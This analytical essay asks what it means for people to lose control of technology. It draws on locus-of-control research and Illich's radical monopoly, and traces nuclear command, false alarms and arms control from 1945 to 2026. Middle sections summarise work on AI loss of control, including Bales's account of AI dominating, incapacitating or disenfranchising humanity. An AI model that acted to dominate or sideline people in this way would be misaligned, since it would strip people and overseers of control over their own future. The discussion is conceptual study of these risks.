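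Winner's interest in consequences is risky because consequences are hard to predict. He had suggested that if a society relied on plutonium for energy, its government might watch citizens more closely to prevent theft. MacKenzie and Wajcman note that the limited recycling of nuclear fuel up to 1999 had not restricted civil liberties. They still think he was right to ask about such effects. When a society adopts a technology, it may also be accepting political and economic changes that nobody has put to a vote.

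### Powerless for a political reason

Even if people stay in control in the way these writers describe, most of Fromm's readers had no power over nuclear weapons. A machinist in Ohio could not choose his country's targets, and his chances of survival were about the same whether generals or a runaway machine chose them. On this view, the original claim is right that people are powerless but wrong about why, because most people never had the power that humanity is supposed to have lost.

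If people use technology to rule others, political action could help in a way that it couldn't if technology followed its own laws. Citizens can vote a government out, a union can bargain over new machines, and a legislature can refuse to pay for a missile or demand to know why it has to be so accurate. For this reason, Scarry wants Americans to use their Constitution against nuclear weapons. Her approach requires enough people to think that the Constitution still gives them some power, but unlike Fromm's, it doesn't require persuading everyone to love life more.

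Political remedies work only to the extent that leaders actually have control. A new president can cancel a missile that the Air Force wanted for its own purposes. A missile built out of fear of a rival country is harder to cancel, because the new president inherits that fear and voters may share it.

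## What it means to be in control or powerless

A machinist who has no say over nuclear weapons may feel powerless, or he may never think about it. Psychologists usually study what people believe about their influence, while engineers and political scientists look at what people could actually change. Fromm moved between these two senses of control, as do many people who argue about whether machines rule us. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even authors who write at length about losing control of AI often don't explain what control is.

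### Asking people how powerless they feel

The American sociologist Melvin Seeman wanted to make alienation measurable. In *On The Meaning of Alienation* (1959), he separated five meanings that earlier writers had given the word: powerlessness, meaninglessness, normlessness, isolation and self-estrangement. He defined powerlessness as a person's expectation that his own behaviour cannot determine the outcomes he seeks. This definition depends on what the person expects rather than how much control he has, so a president who thinks nothing he does will matter is powerless.

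Seeman's wording is close to that of the psychologist Julian Rotter. According to *Parental Antecedents of Locus of Control of Reinforcement*, Rotter treated an expectation as the probability a person assigns to a reward in a particular situation. Powerlessness is then a matter of degree, and the same person can feel it more about some things than others. A man may think he has an 80 per cent chance of finding a better job and almost no chance of changing his country's defence policy.

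Rotter published a questionnaire in 1966 to measure a more general expectation. People with a sense of internal control expect outcomes to depend on their own behaviour or character, while people with a sense of external control expect them to depend on luck, fate or powerful people, or to be unpredictable. Rotter thought this general belief matters most where people have little experience to go on, as *Stability of, and Associations Between, Parent and Child Locus of Control Expectancies* explains. This is a good reason to apply the idea to nuclear war, which hardly anyone has experienced.

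UC San Diego reprints the questionnaire, which has 29 pairs of statements. People choose the statement in each pair that they believe more strongly. Six pairs only disguise the questionnaire's purpose, and each external choice in the other 23 scores one point. In one pair, the choice is between "The average citizen can have an influence in government decisions" and the view that a few powerful people run the world and the little guy can't do much about it.

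Only five of the 23 pairs concern politics or war. A successful surgeon could believe that wars are inevitable and politicians beyond anyone's influence, take full credit for everything else in her life, and score 5 out of 23. Her total would make her look very much in control, even though she has the mix of mastery at work and resignation about politics that Fromm attributed to the middle class. Looking at those five answers separately would test his theory better.

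Even those answers mix two beliefs. One pair is about the influence of the average citizen, and another is about whether "the people can control world events" by taking part in politics. Someone who thinks his own vote makes no difference may still believe that a mass movement can.

Rotter's scale also gives the same point to someone who thinks generals run the arms race and someone who thinks nobody does, though they disagree about this report's main question. *The influence of coping, perceptions of limitations, interference, and locus of control* describes a later questionnaire by the psychologist Hanna Levenson, which has separate scores for belief in control by powerful others and belief in control by chance.

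The psychologist Albert Bandura, quoted in *Systematic review and tools appraisal of prognostic factors of return to work*, distinguished believing that actions determine an outcome from believing that you are capable of those actions. A voter may be certain that a large enough campaign would end the arms race and equally certain that he could never organise one.

### What the questionnaires miss

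None of these scales can detect the feeling of powerlessness that Fromm described. He wrote in 1937 that purely descriptive psychology could barely detect it, because people hide it from themselves. Some of his patients arrived punctually, read everything they could about psychoanalysis and recommended it to their friends. They looked forward to a great change but expected the analysis to produce it without any effort of their own. A patient like this could honestly answer on Rotter's scale that he was almost certain he could make his plans work.

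Seeman's and Rotter's definitions are shallower than Fromm's, but unlike his, they make it fairly easy for researchers to discover that a theory is wrong.

Seeman tested a claim that Fromm shared with many other critics of industrial society, that men with unrewarding jobs would feel more powerless, withdraw from politics and become hostile to other groups. In *On the Personal Consequences of Alienation in Work*, Seeman (1967) studied a random sample of working men in a Swedish community and found little support for any of this. Fromm could reply that the men's powerlessness was unconscious, but he would then need some other sign of it, such as passing up a real chance to influence a decision at work.

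Even among people in similar difficulties, the sense of powerlessness seems to depend partly on how well they think others are doing. In *The Bad Side of a Good Economy*, Liang, Wilson and Schieman (2026) analysed surveys from late 2023 of about 2,500 workers each in the United States and Canada. Workers who were struggling financially felt more powerless if they thought the economy was good than if they thought it was fair or poor. Liang and colleagues suggest that people may blame themselves when everyone else seems to be prospering, much as Fromm had thought, or may feel unfairly deprived.

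The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reported in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that about six in ten American adults thought they had little or no control over whether AI plays a part in their lives. More than half of adults wanted more control, as did more than half of the AI experts Pew surveyed.

These answers measure only the powerlessness that people are aware of feeling. They concern people's own lives, so they don't show whether the same people think voters could regulate AI together. People who feel powerless may also be correct, as a job applicant probably is when he says he can't stop employers from sorting applications with AI.

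### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, when those goals would not come about anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A man who wins the lottery without cheating was not in control of winning, because he could not do it reliably. Companies and whole fields of research can be in control in this sense, as well as individuals.

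They think control requires being able to set goals and replace them when circumstances change. One of their examples is a delivery company. If bad weather closes a road, the company has to send the parcels another way or decide to deliver them late. If it insists on the original route, it may not deliver them at all.

The company also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. It has to find out where its trucks are, decide what to do about a late one, send the driver instructions, then check the result and start again. Control can fail at any of these steps. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that studies only the passengers who use its app, and so cuts routes without noticing how many old people rely on them.

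Next, the company needs enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs its plans. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this requisite variety and used arithmetic to show why it matters. Suppose 12 things can go wrong and the company has 4 responses, each of which leads to a different result for each problem. However well the company chooses, the 12 problems will lead to at least 12/4 = 3 different results, so it cannot guarantee the one it wants. It would need 12 responses to do that.

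Chin and colleagues add that a system's capacity counts only if the system will use it. A powerful heater will not keep a house warm in a blizzard if somebody has set it never to run at full power.

Finally, the goals of everyone in the system must fit together well enough. The driver can dislike the company's plans for expansion as long as he wants to deliver today's parcels. The company can encourage him with a bonus, but if it dictates his every move, he will be less able to deal with an unexpected problem. Organisations therefore often have to leave the details to the people doing the work in order to control the result.

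A company can control its deliveries without controlling how anyone steers. For this reason, Chin and colleagues insist that a claim about control must specify who has it and at what level.

### Losing control to nobody

People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, according to Chin and colleagues. They give the examples of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and journals with fake research papers. A court that receives more fakes than it can check can no longer reliably reach the right verdict, although no AI system has taken it over. The systems that produce the fakes don't have to be especially intelligent if they produce enough of them.

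People can lose power without anyone else gaining it. If forged evidence leaves judges unable to reach sound verdicts, a forger may win his case, but nobody gains the ability the judges have lost. Even the forger would be worse off if courts stopped believing any evidence, including his. This is a difficulty for C. S. Lewis's view that man's power over nature is always some people's power over others.

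The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want, as with the court. In disenfranchisement, they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Gradual disempowerment could lead to disenfranchisement without any domination.

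Disenfranchised people might even be well off. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines AI that acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people can. He compares people in this situation to adults under a legal guardian. People could obey the AI, or they could decide for themselves and get worse results.

Chin and colleagues' definition of control depends on who sets the goals. A man who tells an AI system where he wants to live and lets it find a house is still in control, but he is not if the system also decides where he should want to live, even if he likes the house. Krook goes further, arguing that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. That seems too strong, since people willingly let surgeons make decisions for them during operations.

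Chin and colleagues' definition also works poorly for people who lower their goals. In one of their examples, a man gives up looking for work and applies for unemployment benefits. They treat this as resetting a goal, which is part of being in control. His choice may well be sensible, but the definition would also count a prisoner as in control if he had learned to want only what the guards allow, because he would achieve all his goals.

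Their partial answer is to count it as a failure when a new goal threatens a more important one. The prisoner has not regained control by giving up on leaving his cell, because he still wants to see his family. But this answer works only while his more important goals stay the same. In what Winner calls reverse adaptation, those goals change too, because people come to want whatever their existing systems can supply. Recognising this loss of control requires comparing what people can do now with what they wanted before they adapted.

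### Responsibility, and whether control is good

Debates over weapons that select their own targets produced a more demanding standard, "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it, which they called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. A landmine fails this condition because it explodes under a child just as it does under a soldier. Tracing means at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. An officer who approves targets chosen by a system he doesn't understand fails this condition, even if he presses the button himself.

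Chin and colleagues' definition of control does not require good reasons. A dictator whose police reliably arrest his critics has excellent control by this definition, so control is not always good. According to their summary, the philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not, so some forms of control over AI may not be good either. Another philosopher, Vacek, replied that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable.

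Nyholm's question is important even if no machine has interests of its own. A company that fully controls the AI system monitoring its staff also has more control over the staff, who might prefer the company to have less. "Keeping AI under human control" can therefore be good for some people and bad for others.

### A city built around cars

A city can come to depend on cars, even though a car does nothing without a driver. Suppose everyone in a city rides the bus to work, and the trip takes 30 minutes. Driving takes 20 while the roads are empty, so some people buy cars. Traffic then slows everyone down, and the bus company loses fares and cuts services. Eventually, driving takes 40 minutes and the bus takes 60. The drivers chose the faster option at every stage, yet they now spend 10 minutes longer getting to work than when everyone took the bus, and people who can't drive spend 30 minutes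 longer.

The social critic Ivan Illich called this kind of dependence a radical monopoly in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). Cars have a radical monopoly if people can no longer get where they need to go on foot, whereas a car maker has an ordinary monopoly if people can buy only its cars. Competition between car makers does not end a radical monopoly, because people still cannot manage without a car.

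In *Energy and Equity* (1974), Illich estimated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the time he worked to pay for it, to travel 7,500 miles. That is about 4.7 miles an hour, little faster than walking. The comparison is rather unfair, since nobody could walk to a job 30 miles away every day, but Illich would answer that the job is that far away because everyone has a car.

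In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) want developers to favour AI that works like a tool and strengthens people's autonomy, rather than AI that acts by itself. This would help with the dangers of AI acting on its own, but people can still come to depend on a tool of this kind, as they did with cars.

The definitions give different verdicts on the city.

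| Definition | Has anyone lost control? | Who, and over what? |
|---|---|---|
| Felt powerlessness | Perhaps not | Most drivers probably feel in charge; people who can't drive may not |
| Setting and reaching goals | Yes, for some goals | Residents who want to live without a car, and a council that wants less traffic |
| Meaningful human control | Not over any one car | Possibly everyone, over the traffic as a whole |
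| Incapacitation | Yes | People without cars, over getting to work and the shops |
| Radical monopoly | Yes | Everyone who could once get about on foot |

A driver on his way to work easily meets Chin and colleagues' conditions, because he picks his destination, watches the road and can brake or take another street. The council is in a worse position. It may want less traffic, but the road engineers it employs to keep cars moving defeat that larger aim by doing their job well, since each road they widen makes driving more attractive.

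Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control can apply to one car or to the whole road system, with different results. Each car responds to its driver's reasons, and the driver is responsible if he hits someone, but it is much harder to find anyone responsible for the traffic. Bales's other two forms of disempowerment don't apply, because a car cannot exercise power over people or decide their future.

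Fromm's idea of idolatry would apply only to some of the drivers. A woman might drive because the bus takes an hour, and remember that people built the city this way. She depends on her car without worshipping it. Fromm's idea would fit her better if she thought the city could not have been built any other way.

### Four questions to ask

Anyone who claims that people have lost control of a technology should be able to say who lost control, what they no longer control, when they had more control, and whether they could regain it by giving something up.

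"We have lost control to the car" leaves unclear who has lost control and what they have lost. In the imaginary city, residents who can't drive can no longer get to work in half an hour. Drivers take ten minutes longer but can still go where they like, and the local car dealer has probably profited. Complaints about what technology has done to "humanity" usually lump such groups together, although they have lost different things and some have lost nothing.

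The comparison with an earlier time is necessary because, as Chin and colleagues note, some writers argue that people never controlled technology and so cannot lose control of it. That argument is fair in the case of the machinist in Ohio, who never chose his country's nuclear targets, but not in the case of the bus passengers, who had a half-hour journey before the services were cut. The answer can also depend on the date chosen. Compared with a time before buses, even a resident without a car may be able to reach more of the city now.

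Whether people could regain control depends on what they are able to do, which a survey of how powerless they feel does not measure. The council could run half-empty buses every five minutes for several years and give them lanes that cars now use. If enough people returned to the bus, the journey might take 30 minutes again. The residents' loss is therefore reversible, but drivers' journeys would be slower at first, and taxpayers would pay for the buses. Children, who cannot drive, would be among those who benefit most, but they cannot vote for the council that would have to make these changes.

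## Whether nuclear weapons ever controlled their makers

No nuclear weapon has ever launched itself or overridden an order, so any claim that the bomb came to control its makers has to show that they lost control in some other way. Those makers included the physicists who invented the bomb, the presidents who funded it and the officers who kept it ready. They lost different kinds of control at different times, and some lost very little.

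### The scientists of 1945

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. After chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, he asked other physicists to keep their results secret from Hitler's government. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Any physicist could keep quiet about his own work, but this did little good unless the others did the same. In the summer of 1939 Szilard helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Once the American government took up the work, Szilard could no longer decide what it was for.

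After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some scientists asked whether the bomb was still necessary. In June a committee at the University of Chicago advised against a surprise attack on Japan. The physicist James Franck led the committee, and its members included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg. The Franck Report proposed showing the bomb to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control the weapon. It warned that the arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration".

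The government's own panel of scientists, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, reported on 16 June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems.

In July the head of the Chicago laboratory asked 150 of its scientists how the bomb should be used. Only 23 wanted to use it in the most militarily effective way. The largest group, 69, preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and 39 preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers. Szilard and 69 colleagues then signed a petition, dated 17 July, asking the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the terms in detail and had refused to surrender. General Leslie Groves,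 who ran the bomb project, held the petition until 1 August, and President Truman, who was in Germany, apparently never saw it.

The scientists lost their say over the bomb to a government, as C. S. Lewis would have expected. But those who objected had also failed to persuade Oppenheimer's panel, and most of them kept working. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. His resignation did not change the outcome, though a few hundred resignations in 1943 might have.

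It is less clear how much control Truman himself had. On 25 July the Air Force received orders to drop the first bomb when the weather allowed, after about 3 August, and to drop more as soon as they were ready. The orders did not require Truman to approve each attack. Local commanders moved the second attack forward by two days because of the forecast, and it destroyed much of Nagasaki on 9 August. Groves later described Truman's decision as "one of noninterference". On 10 August Truman ordered that nobody should drop another atomic bomb without his express permission, and nobody did. He had been able to stop the attacks all along, but they would have continued unless he intervened.

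### Thirty thousand warheads

The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945. The table shows how many warheads it and its main rival later had available for use. The American figures up to 1986 are the government's own, and the Soviet ones are estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. The 2026 figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026).

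| Year | United States | Soviet Union / Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | about 5 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | about 1,600 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | about 8,300 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | about 40,000 |
| 2026 | about 3,700 | about 4,400 |

The United States had about 840 warheads when Eisenhower took office in January 1953 and more than twenty times as many when he left eight years later, although he repeatedly said that this was more than anyone could need. In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the historian David Alan Rosenberg traced much of the growth to how the military calculated its requirements. Better intelligence revealed more Soviet targets, each target justified more weapons, and new factories were already producing the material for them. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, had little reason to stop adding targets. This is close to what Winner called reverse adaptation, since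 the planners found uses for what the factories could supply.

The table fits McNamara's account of action and reaction rather badly. The United States added some 18,000 warheads in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union had few. After 1967 the American total fell while the Soviet one rose nearly fivefold. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's secretary of defense, said of the Soviet programme in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

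The record suggests that Eisenhower had control over the nuclear stockpile that he did not fully use. He could have refused to approve the production plans, as he refused other military requests. But he could exercise that control only by arguing over details with the officers who chose the targets and calculated what it would take to destroy them.

### The first war plan

By 1960 the Air Force and the Navy had separate plans to attack some of the same targets. Eisenhower ordered them to produce a single plan to end the duplication, and that December planners in Omaha finished SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962. In a full attack, American forces would have used more than 3,200 weapons against about 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allied countries.

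Eisenhower sent his science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha to review the nuclear war plan. Kistiakowsky reported that the planners were using far more explosive power than they needed. They demanded such certainty of destruction that, by one Navy calculation, they would have required 300 to 500 kilotons for a target like Hiroshima, which a bomb of about 15 kilotons had destroyed. Eisenhower said the report frightened the devil out of him, but he approved the plan with a few weeks left in office.

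David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, asked at a briefing what would happen if China were not in the war. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, replied that he hoped nobody would think of leaving China out, because that would wreck the plan. Shoup said that a plan to kill hundreds of millions of Chinese in a war that might not be theirs was not the American way. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on war plans for the Pentagon, recalled in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the Joint Chiefs expected the attack to kill about 325 million people in the Soviet Union and China. He put the total at about 600 million when he included deaths in other countries, many from fallout on neutrals and allies.

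Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote in July 1961 that the plan was "dangerously rigid" and might leave the president very little choice in a crisis. In September, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the plan's options depended mostly on how much warning there was. Nobody could quickly rewrite the plan once a war had begun.

A president who alone can order a nuclear attack, but has only one plan for it, controls whether there is a war but hardly anything about it. Eisenhower and Kennedy could no longer choose a response that fitted the occasion, because that choice had passed to a staff in Omaha. McNamara recovered part of it with a new plan that let a president spare cities or leave out China, but the recovery did not last. When General George Lee Butler took over Strategic Air Command in 1991 and went through the target list himself, he found more than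 10,000 targets and called the plan the most absurd document he had ever reviewed. He cut the list by more than half, which suggests that nobody senior had tried very hard to reduce it before.

### Who could give the order

Presidents also delegated some of their authority. A surprise attack might kill the president or cut his communications, so by the end of 1959 Eisenhower had issued instructions that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if they were under attack and could not reach him. Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a commander facing a large Russian action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if the telephone failed. Kennedy and Johnson nevertheless kept such instructions in force. Ellsberg, who had visited bases across the Pacific, reported that the Pacific commander had passed the authority to subordinates, and that atmospheric conditions interrupted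 the commander's communications with Washington on most days.

The political scientist Peter Feaver describes the problem as a conflict between "always" and "never". Leaders want their weapons always to work when they give the order, and never to go off otherwise. Giving commanders advance authority to use the weapons helps with the first goal but makes the second harder to meet.

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, its captain, exhausted and cut off from Moscow, thought war had begun and told his men to prepare the torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a more senior officer on board, talked him out of it. Other witnesses remembered less drama. In either account, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could influence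 what happened on B-59.

Shorter warning times made the conflict worse. A missile takes about half an hour to cross between continents, and the military would use several minutes of that to detect and assess the launch and several more to pass on an order. Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have "six minutes" to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. Missiles from submarines near the coast could leave even less time. A president could still refuse to launch, but he could not find out much before deciding.

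Perimeter, the Soviet system for responding to a surprise attack, entered service in 1985. Western writers nicknamed it the Dead Hand. Although it sounds like a weapon outside human control, it relied on people at two stages, according to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it and later described it to the journalist David Hoffman. The leadership first had to switch it on during a crisis. If instruments then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the General Staff went dead, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that flew over the country broadcasting the order to fire.

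Soviet designers considered making Perimeter fully automatic, but the leadership rejected the idea. The system kept people in the decision, though they would have been junior officers relying only on instruments to work out what had happened, with no superior alive to consult. Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation after their own deaths could wait when a warning was doubtful. This is a serious argument, but it holds only if leaders trust the machinery more than they fear the incoming missiles. It also doesn't explain why the system was kept secret from the people it should have deterred.

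### False alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles, and concluded after about six minutes that there was no attack. Somebody had fed a training exercise into the live warning system.

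In June 1980 there was another false alarm, with a different cause. The headquarters constantly sent out test messages reporting 000 missiles, and a faulty 46-cent computer chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was reportedly about to wake the president after a night-time call about 2,200 missiles when he learned in another call that it was a mistake. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

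The most famous false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, when US-Soviet relations were at their worst in years. At a warning centre south of Moscow, the computer reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the satellites were new and unreliable, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He later said that he had not been certain. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

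The common claim that Petrov saved the world is overstated. Had he reported the alarm as real, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and Soviet leaders would probably have waited for radar confirmation before firing. But they would have had only a few minutes left to decide, during a tense month, based on a report from an officer who trusted the warning system.

### Are such accidents normal?

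Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, used incidents like these to compare two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Charles Perrow, the sociologist who introduced the term "normal accident", had argued that a system is bound to have serious accidents if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody foresees and too quickly for anyone to step in. A university meets only the first condition, but a nuclear power station meets both, and Perrow thought nuclear weapons did too.

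Other researchers, many of them at Berkeley, had studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. They found that leaders put safety first, equipment had backups, staff trained constantly and could act on their own judgment, and the organisations learned from their mistakes.

Because there had never been an accidental nuclear war, Sagan tested the theories by searching the archives for near misses and looking at how the military had responded to them. He had expected the nuclear forces, with their discipline and almost unlimited money, to support the Berkeley researchers' theory, but most of what he found fitted Perrow's better.

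In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Alarms then rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the system wrongly, so it rang the bell that ordered fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots were ready to go when an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his headlights to stop them.

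Backup warning systems could themselves cause false alarms. Three days later, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba and heading for Florida. Its operators had been running a test tape simulating such an attack when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the combination confused them. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It was there to watch the American radar station, so that headquarters could tell a Soviet attack on the station from a communications failure. If the bomber had hit the station and a bomb had gone off, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once and received a report of a nuclear explosion, as it would in an attack.

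A second sensor may help less than expected if it shares a source of error with the first. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm one day in 1,000. If their faults are unrelated, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. But if a shared fault, such as a test tape in the computer that serves both, also sets off the two together one day in 10,000, a double false alarm comes about once in 27 years. The shared fault then causes nearly all the double false alarms, and a third sensor connected to the same computer would not prevent it.

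The military did not reliably learn from its mistakes either. A test tape caused a false alarm in 1962, and another caused a worse one in 1979. Sagan found that officers who reported mistakes risked blame, and that their superiors had a reputation to protect.

Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, objected that they had described how some organisations achieve unusually good records, and had never promised that such organisations could not fail. That is fair, and it narrows the disagreement, since both sides can accept that training and backups reduce accidents. But Perrow thought the remaining risk in a few systems was still too large to live with, and he wanted to give up nuclear weapons altogether. On Sagan's evidence, once governments had put thousands of warheads on alert, they could not guarantee that none would ever go off by mistake, and they may never have been able to.

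### The evidence for control

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945. American presidents could have used one in Korea or Vietnam without much fear of retaliation from the enemy they were fighting, and Soviet leaders could have done so in Afghanistan. They accepted stalemate or defeat instead.

Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that deterrence cannot explain why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945 against opponents that had none. She attributed this largely to a moral norm that grew after 1945, partly through protest and diplomacy, until leaders hardly considered the weapons usable. Some of her strongest evidence comes from John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who disliked the norm. He complained in 1953 that the government must somehow remove the "taboo" on nuclear weapons, but he failed to remove it.

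Presidents had other motives too. They worried about what the Soviet Union would do, about their allies, and about whether a bomb would have much effect on guerrillas in a jungle. The norm also seems weaker among the public than Tannenwald's argument suggests. In surveys that Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, a clear majority of Americans approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Leaders may be more reluctant than the respondents were, because giving the order is much harder than answering a survey, but a taboo that depends on a few leaders is less secure than one that most voters share.

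Governments also took back some of the control they had given away. In 1960 a group from Congress visited bases in Europe and found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single young soldier. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons there, so that nobody could arm them without a code. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, later said that Strategic Air Command had installed similar locks on its missiles at home but set the codes to eight zeros so that the locks could not delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, officers had quietly overruled civilian leaders because they worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorized one.

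The test bans were partial successes. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. This reduced fallout, which had frightened people worldwide, but the signatories went on to test hundreds of weapons underground. A 1996 treaty bans all tests, but it has never entered into force because several of the countries that must ratify it have not. Even so, only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion between the summer of 1998 and the end of 2025.

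Treaties with inspections did more to reduce numbers. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles, about 2,700 in total, and each let the other's inspectors watch. L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* puts the peak world total of nuclear weapons at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Further agreements and the end of the Cold War helped bring that total down to about 12,000 today, a fall of more than 80 per cent, which shows that arsenals can shrink as well as grow.

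South Africa dismantled its entire nuclear arsenal. Its white minority government had secretly built six bombs and begun a seventh by the time F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered their destruction, the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons, and in 1993 he told parliament about the program. International inspectors checked the records and the material. When de Klerk gave the order, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat had faded, and the bombs were an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. Many people also suspect that he did not want to leave them to the coming Black majority government.

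South Africa's case proves that a government can build nuclear weapons and then get rid of them. It is weaker evidence about Washington or Moscow, because South Africa had a handful of bombs, no nuclear rival and few jobs that depended on the weapons.

### Luck or control?

McNamara, who took part in the deliberations, said late in life that luck had prevented nuclear war in 1962. His view deserves respect, but luck explains some of the record much better than the rest. Truman's order of 10 August 1945 and de Klerk's of 1989 were decisions, and a president's refusal is enough to explain why a bomb isn't used. Luck matters for the accidents and false alarms, which could have turned out differently without anyone wanting them to.

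The absence of an accidental war does not show how much luck mattered because, as with Fromm's forecast, many years of peace are possible even when the risk is serious. If ten incidents each had a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance that all ten ended peacefully.

Whether an incident shows luck or control depends on how many independent safeguards remained when it ended, and whether someone had put them there for that purpose. The 1979 alarm shows fairly good control, despite how bad it looks, because officers checked the sensors as their procedures required and nobody asked the president for a decision. Volk Field shows less control because no procedure called for stopping the fighters with a car, although they were there to shoot down bombers and their take-off would not have been an attack on anyone. In January 1961, a bomber broke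 up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had kept one of them from exploding. This counts as control because an engineer had designed the switch to do so, but relying on a single switch left little margin for failure.

Armed forces could turn Petrov's case into an experiment, and perhaps some have. If a hundred trained officers faced the same screen without knowing it was a test, and 95 of them reported a false alarm, the Soviet system had worked more or less as it should. If only ten did, the world was lucky in who was on duty that night. It would also help to know whether the same faults return after a repair. Test tapes caused false alarms in both 1962 and 1979, which is strong evidence that the world was lucky.

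I think leaders have mostly controlled whether to start a nuclear war on purpose, but they have had much less control over the risk of starting one by mistake than they believed at the time.

### Arsenals after New START

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were available for use. The United States and Russia have about 86 per cent of all warheads, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count by the Federation of American Scientists. China has about 620, twenty more than a year earlier.

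The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) points out that the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. Kristensen and Korda think new warheads may soon outnumber those dismantled each year.

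The American programme to build the Sentinel, a new land-based missile, seems to illustrate the technological momentum that Hughes wrote about. The government approved it after dismissing apparently workable and much cheaper alternatives. It is now at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost. Because of the delay, the existing missiles must stay in service until at least 2050, which shows that the United States could have kept them for longer than it claimed.

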